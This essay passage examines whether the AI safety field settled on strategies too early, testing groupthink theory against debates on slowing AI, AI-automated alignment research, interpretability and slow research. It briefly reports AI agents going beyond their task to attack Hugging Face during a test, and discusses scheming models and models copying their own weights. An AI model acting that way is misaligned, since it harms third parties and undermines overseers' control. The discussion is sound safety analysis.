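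A funder could cheaply test whether having an excuse for failure frees people to propose odd ideas. It would tell a random half of its applicants that it expects most projects to fail and will not hold failure against them. Reviewers who do not know which applicants were told this would then rate how unusual each proposal is. The test would not show whether pessimism provides such an excuse.

Testing pessimism itself would take longer, since the Yale experiment on nuclear war suggests that a single message will not change how hopeful people are. Someone could follow a few hundred researchers for several years and ask them every six months how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, how likely it is that a better plan than their team's exists. The questions have to be separate because Janis's theory concerns only the second. Comparing what people proposed before and after Yudkowsky's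 post would not replace this study, because OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and the attention it brought to AI would have changed what people proposed anyway.

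## Has the field settled on strategies too early?

Strategy in AI safety results from choices that many organisations make separately. Nobody can reverse it in a single meeting, whereas Kennedy and his advisers could have called off the Bay of Pigs landing in one. Janis's theory of groupthink applies, at most, to some of the groups making these choices.

### Who makes the choices

The managers of AI companies decide whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it and how many staff work on its safety. Outside the companies, funders decide much of what happens. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most independent organisations rely on donors, who often have strong ties to effective altruism. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to work on the transition to powerful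 AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is also Transformer's main funder. Training programmes such as MATS, which depend on the same group of donors, influence what newcomers work on through the mentors they offer.

People move between these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR has also hired people from AI companies and funders. People who move may bring unquestioned assumptions with them.

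A field can also converge without anyone suppressing a doubt. Suppose ten young researchers choose a topic one after another, each with only a weak hunch about which is best. The first two choose the same topic. The third has a hunch that another would be better, but two people seem to disagree with her, so she follows them. The fourth sees three people in agreement and does the same. The tenth sees nine people in agreement, although their choices reflect only the first two hunches. Economists call this an information cascade, and everyone in it behaves sensibly. Ole Jorgensen, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that many people in the field were probably deferring to others without realising it.

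For four strategic choices, the public record is detailed enough to examine which alternatives people considered, why they rejected them, whether they later reconsidered them, and what else could explain the result.

### Slowing AI down

For most of the field's history, its members hardly discussed trying to slow AI development. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea, although they often agreed that they should not speed AI up. In her caricature of the conversation she had heard over the years, some people try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and give up after a decade and a half. When others suggest stopping anyone from building the dangerous kind, the first group replies that coordinating so many people is unrealistic.

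Grace objected that her colleagues treated huge technical obstacles as a reason for huge efforts, but political obstacles as a reason to drop the subject. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI would work, but she wanted people to think about the options before dismissing them all.

Some of the reasons she had heard for dropping the subject were serious. One was that less careful developers would take the lead, which is the argument Anthropic now makes against pausing alone. Another was that regulators might not understand the technology well enough to control it. A third was that safety work might be most useful shortly before dangerous systems exist, in which case the best course would be to get close to the danger and then stop.

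Other reasons had less to do with safety. Some people found it painful to side with Luddites, loved the puzzle of building a mind, or hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death. They also disliked conflict. One argument the blogger Scott Alexander had given against campaigning for slower progress was that it would betray AI developers, who were good and useful friends of the safety community. Grace agreed with another writer that the subject had been almost taboo.

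This is the closest thing in the public record to concurrence-seeking across the field, since people seem to have avoided an option partly because raising it would offend their friends. Cohesion, another of Janis's conditions, explains this better than stress does. People ignored the option even in years when they expected AGI to take longer than they do now, and the motives Grace lists are mostly friendship, taste and ambition.

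Grace listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics, to show that restraint is ordinary. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists halted some early experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on guidelines. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a human being, although the countries that could do so have no treaty against it. These cases are good evidence that people can slow a valuable technology, but they do less to answer the worry about an arms race, because a country that forgoes human cloning does not expect to be defeated by a rival that pursues it.

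Grace acknowledged that she saw only a small part of a large community, and that some people had worked on versions of the idea under other names, such as coordinating to delay the release of dangerous systems. So her essay is good evidence that the people around her neglected the option, but weaker evidence about the rest of the community.

### The option returns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The developers did not pause, but MIRI turned to policy that year and slowing AI became a normal subject of debate.

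By 2026 people inside the companies were discussing it too. Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although no formal agreement yet bound the companies. On 12 September Amodei published his own call to slow down. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

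At the end of November, Anthropic went further and postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued.

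From both Janis's theory and threat-rigidity theory, we would expect people to hold on to their existing plans as the danger seemed greater and the deadline closer. Instead, they returned to an option they had ignored when they had more time.

However, evidence about AI systems grew along with urgency between 2022 and 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said he had hardened his position because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These events made the danger seem closer, but they were also new evidence about how AI systems behave, so even people who were not under stress would have reconsidered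 their plans.

Hope had also risen. In 2022 people dismissed slowing AI because they thought coordination was impossible. Then the public took the warnings more seriously than MIRI had expected, and rival companies began to copy one another's precautions. Under Janis and Mann's theory, people reconsider an option when they come to believe it might work. This history is therefore evidence against the idea that threat alone stops people from looking for other options, but it is consistent with Janis and Mann's claim about hope.

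It is also possible that some people never rejected slowing down and only thought that 2022 was too early. In September Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Grace had heard a very similar argument in 2022 for getting close to dangerous AI and then stopping. Someone who held this view throughout would have opposed a slowdown in 2022 and supported one in 2026 without changing strategy. It is hard to tell who did, because someone who had been wrong in 2022 could now give the same explanation.

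Money is another possible influence. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a share offering when Amodei's essay appeared. The company went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and announced the delay eleven days later. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article on the delay, cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that slowing down suits the companies, because each new model costs more than the last and investors can more easily see how a company that spends less will make a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also recommended them that day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia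 sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Both his opinion and the AI companies' opinions match their interests, which is a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people making them.

Four companies adopted a new position within nine hours, which is very little time. A wish to preserve harmony is an unlikely motive, because they are rivals with a long history of feuds. In this they differ from the single committee whose quick first decision McCauley found in the missile crisis. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said that the subject had dominated discussions at his company for weeks. Most of the companies had agreed to very little, and Elon Musk's whole endorsement was three words long.

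The companies have reopened only part of the question. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks long, and Amodei wants to discuss how to build powerful AI as well as whether to. OpenAI's leaders went slightly further. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve, and said they would give up superintelligence if building it meant losing human control.

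Slowing down also has critics within AI safety. Some argue that faster chips would accumulate during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended, or that a pause would confine alignment researchers to weak models and push development into countries with looser rules. Three of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* considered campaigning for a pause a mistake, and one supported it. The field neglected these serious objections for as long as it neglected the idea of slowing down.

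### Leaving alignment research to AI

Many safety researchers expect AI to do much of the alignment work itself. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Hobbhahn asked what researchers would need to do first. He imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan if doing so delayed it by no more than three months.

Hobbhahn thought the company had to keep thieves, and the model itself, from copying the model's weights. He thought it also had to be sure that the first AI able to greatly speed up alignment research was not scheming, or at least could not succeed at it. The company could then use that AI to compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one, and the results would help make the next system safe.

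He openly assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, that governments would make no major changes, and that researchers would have little more than better versions of the tools they already had. He called these assumptions conservative, and for designing safety methods they are, because a method that works without outside help will also work with it. But a plan based on the assumption that nobody will stop racing leaves out work on getting them to stop, and if enough people plan this way, nobody tries to prove the assumption wrong.

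A commenter called Akash raised this objection almost at once. He thought the assumption about governments was plausible but wanted to see a second plan built on the opposite assumption. Under that plan, researchers would demonstrate dangerous abilities to officials, practise explaining the risks to them, and work out what the other companies should do if one pulled far ahead. He also listed reasons for uncertainty about how the US government would react, including how suddenly ChatGPT had got its attention. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write that plan. Another reader said that any good way out of an international race would have to involve governments, and another wanted campaigners to have a treaty ready in case politicians became interested.

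Another respondent criticised the core of the plan, arguing that detecting a scheming model helps only if the company then stops using it, and that a company in a race might not stop. He also thought Hobbhahn had said too little about how to align the model in the first place.

People did not suppress the alternatives. Hobbhahn invited criticism, asked funders to offer a prize for a better plan, and listed his own plan's faults, including some contradictions. Later posts linked to his include a contest for better safety plans and a discussion of why companies would use human-level AI for alignment research at all. His early advisers were a narrower group. The eight people he thanked for comments included Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose methods are central to the plan.

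By late 2026, one of Hobbhahn's assumptions looked too pessimistic, since Anthropic had accepted a delay without a law requiring it. The delay was about half the three months his hypothetical company would have tolerated. Anthropic also adopted something close to one of his proposals, that AI companies use each advance for safety work first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of future models, but may use it for safety work during that time.

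The value of two weeks depends on how well the plan to use AI for safety research works. If AI can do 100 years of safety research in a year, 14 days are worth almost four years of human work. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would be worth 16 to 25 years. If AI only makes researchers somewhat faster, 14 days are worth a few weeks, and the rule achieves little. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, and attendees of the 2026 summit disagreed about whether such a plan was a real strategy.

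The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that the plan's second condition will hold. OpenAI's agents went beyond their task during a test, when developers would expect to have the most control. An AI doing alignment research would need wide access to a company's systems, and could do more damage with that access than an agent in a test.

Some Anthropic employees may be willing to trust AI with much more than research. Lotz mentions an earlier report by her colleague Madison Mills that there is a consensus among some of them that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. If the report is right, a group inside one company has agreed on an enormous question on which people elsewhere strongly disagree. That would be a better case for Janis's theory than anything in the public discussion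 of Hobbhahn's plan. Outsiders can't tell from a press report whether the employees examined the alternatives.

Access to models is a simpler explanation for the plan's popularity. The companies have the best models and the most computing power, and the plan gives them work they already do well. Independent researchers who hope to influence the companies have a reason to propose methods the companies would accept, and the companies would not accept a plan that requires them to stop.

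### The rush into interpretability

Much interpretability research is "mechanistic", meaning it tries to trace how a model arrives at its answers, for example by finding the part that becomes active when the model is about to lie. This could help with the problem that worried Hobbhahn, because a model that can fool people with its words may be less able to hide its internal workings.

The subject has attracted many young researchers. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, it was one of the three directions that most excited the interviewees, along with governance research and tests of what models can do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and, according to Transformer, attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. In 2025, the same week Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced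 that it was pulling back from some of its work on the subject.

If Hendrycks is right about the cause, a few influential people set a direction and others followed because the money and jobs were there. This would resemble the leader's favoured plan in Janis's model, but the mechanism would be different, because a student who chooses interpretability for the funding may have compared several topics first. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a similar explanation in a 2024 paper for why academics had joined in, writing that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

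Fear is an even less convincing explanation for the field's interest in interpretability, because someone desperate for a quick remedy would be unlikely to reverse-engineer a system with billions of parts. Interpretability is slow basic science, and it appeals to the curiosity that Grace described in people who want to understand how minds work. Hobbhahn, who was planning for short timelines, assumed that the field would make no major breakthrough in interpretability. He still wanted companies to run simple tests on models' internal activity, because these take few resources and might catch a scheming model.

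Specialists in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and so reinvented existing methods. This complaint is better evidence of a defective process, because it describes a failure to use expert advice, one of Janis's seven signs. Reinventing methods wastes time whether or not interpretability is a good choice.

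DeepMind's partial withdrawal shows that at least one large organisation was able to change course. What it implies about the rest of the field depends on why the team withdrew. Disappointing results are evidence about the method, and other teams should ask whether their own are better. But a team may also be right to leave because AGI seems close, even if it has learned nothing against the method. Those who stay should neither treat the withdrawal as a refutation nor dismiss it. In September 2026, Amodei still named interpretability as one of the things a slower pace would give researchers time for.

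One organisation dropping a strategy while others keep it is also consistent with a healthy division of effort. It would be a sign of trouble if they all took up the strategy together and later dropped it together.

### Work that takes decades

Research that needs twenty years is the strategy most likely to suffer from short timelines, and it has the least evidence. Nobody has published how much money or how many researchers moved from slow projects to fast ones as forecasts shortened. Coefficient Giving's total spending does not show this shift, because a one-year grant can support a twenty-year programme.

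There are some indirect signs that the field has settled too early. Hobbhahn wrote that he was less interested in suggestions that began with "If we had substantially more time". This was reasonable in a post about short timelines, but a researcher whose idea needed more time would have learned that it was unwelcome there. One reply described people who study the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents, which is usually slow research. Its writer thought they usually had no plan for short timelines because they assumed that everyone would die in that case. If so, these researchers work on long timelines while others work on short ones, which is roughly the division of labour that a portfolio needs, provided that both groups get support.

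The field's clearest shift has been from theory to experiment, and there is a good explanation for it besides haste. In his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended MIRI's early mathematical research, saying that no capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. He thought that once they did, all the best work was empirical. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also interviewed, said that purely theoretical projects had not gone well and expected the current ones to go the same way. Leaving a line of research because it has failed, or because a better tool has appeared, is not settling too early.

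One reader of the interviews thought the field was too slow to move beyond theory. In his view, researchers could have started some experiments years earlier, for instance on programs that play the board game Go, one of which they later showed how to defeat. If he is right, this is the opposite of the error that short timelines should cause.

Slow work can be worth funding even for people who expect AGI soon. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 15% chance that AGI will come after 2046, and that a twenty-year project started now would have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe in that case. The project would improve the overall odds of success by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the funder also supports nineteen fast projects, and a twentieth would add one point in the other 85% of cases, or 0.85 points overall. The slow project is the better choice, although the funder thinks it will probably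 be useless. The answer would change if the slow project's chance of success were 5%, or if the funder supported only two fast projects and a third would add much more than the twentieth.

The slowdown of 2026 does little for research that needs decades. An extra year or two is more useful to a team that needs three years than to one that needs twenty. A treaty that halted development for a generation would help slow projects most, but the people who support one are not the company leaders who now favour pacing.

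Funders could settle much of the uncertainty because they know what applicants proposed, how long each project would take and which ones they turned down. If the share of long projects among applications fell as forecasts shortened, people had become less likely to propose them. If funders received as many as before but rejected more, the change came from the funders. Neither result would show that the change was a mistake, but they would point to different remedies.

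### Scoring the four cases

The table below compares the cases using Janis's seven signs of a defective decision. The scores are judgements about the public record, and "partly" means that some people showed the sign while others clearly did not. The first column covers the years before Grace's essay, when researchers favoured technical work over attempts to slow AI.

| Sign of a defective decision | Ignoring a slowdown, before 2023 | Leaving alignment research to AI | Interpretability | Abandoning slow projects |
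|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few options discussed | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
| Objectives not surveyed | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preferred option not re-examined | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Rejected options not revisited | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Little expert advice | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Unwelcome information ignored | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear |
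| No contingency plans | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the field's early strategic choices, neglecting to consider slowing AI has turned out worst, although people did re-examine the technical work they preferred. MIRI declared its programme a failure two years before Grace published her essay. The field could see that its first choice was going badly without returning to slowing AI, an option it had rejected.

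Hobbhahn's plan scores best, partly because he published it. Anyone who posts a plan on LessWrong and asks for criticism will appear open to unwelcome information. The leaders of an AI company may have discussed the same plan in private and shown every sign on the list. Hobbhahn complained that the companies had not published detailed plans, so outsiders cannot score the decisions that matter most. He also admitted that he had not said how much risk he would accept or how much a company should spend to reduce it, so the plan scores "partly" on objectives.

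Many of the scores are "unclear", especially for slow projects, where the decisions took place in grant meetings and private career choices. These scores are not even mild evidence for or against groupthink. The table does weaken the argument that fear and short deadlines are the main cause of bad decisions in AI safety. If they were, we would expect a recent choice to have the worst record, but an old one does.

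### What insiders call mistakes

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked its 17 experts what big mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments, eight that it was too insular, and six that it had communicated badly. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had played some part in founding all three. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Four said too few people thought for themselves, and three that the movement had underestimated politics and public opinion.

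These counts include only people who raised a point without being asked about it specifically, so the other eight may also have thought the movement relied too much on abstract arguments. The interviewer also did not choose the 17 to be representative. The answers are more useful as a list of explanations than as a poll.

Several of the explanations concern what people enjoyed and whom they trusted. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that researchers wanted a technical solution because they found technical work fun. Jamie Bernardi attributed the neglect of policy to a general mistrust of governments and too little faith in coordination. Both explanations fit Grace's account, and neither depends on short timelines.

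One reader defended the early focus on technical work. He thought the people who first worried about AI were unusually bad at politics, so they would probably have failed at it or made things worse. They may have been right to wait until more politically talented people joined. This is plausible for the founders, but it does not explain why they did not look for such people sooner. Grace complained that people had avoided thinking about the option, and thinking about it requires no political talent.

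Critics also contradict one another. In the interviews, four people worried that some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought the field was too afraid of phrases like "AI might take over". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a violent attack, criticises the movement for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. It also criticises recent protests for making demands too hedged to rally many people. A reader of the interviews noticed that the list of mistakes seemed to fall into two halves, each a criticism of the other.

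Many of the 17 experts interviewed thought the main danger was that a misaligned AI would take over, but more of them opposed the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. The experts gave their names, so they were willing to share their doubts publicly. This is strong evidence against groupthink across the whole field, since they would not have raised such different complaints in a group that suppresses dissent.

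Disagreement among interviewed experts is weaker evidence about individual organisations, because experts who disagree about everything may still work for employers who each allow only some of the possible answers. Two former OpenAI researchers described such limits to Transformer. One remembered a large staff of lawyers, communications people and policy specialists who checked papers for anything unflattering and commented mostly on how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said people avoided projects if they expected the company to block publication. The other said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

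A researcher in that position censors herself much as Schlesinger did, but she may do it without fearing extinction or her colleagues' displeasure. She has concluded that the paper would never be published. A safety team of such people could leave out the same alternatives year after year, even if its members might describe those alternatives frankly to an interviewer.
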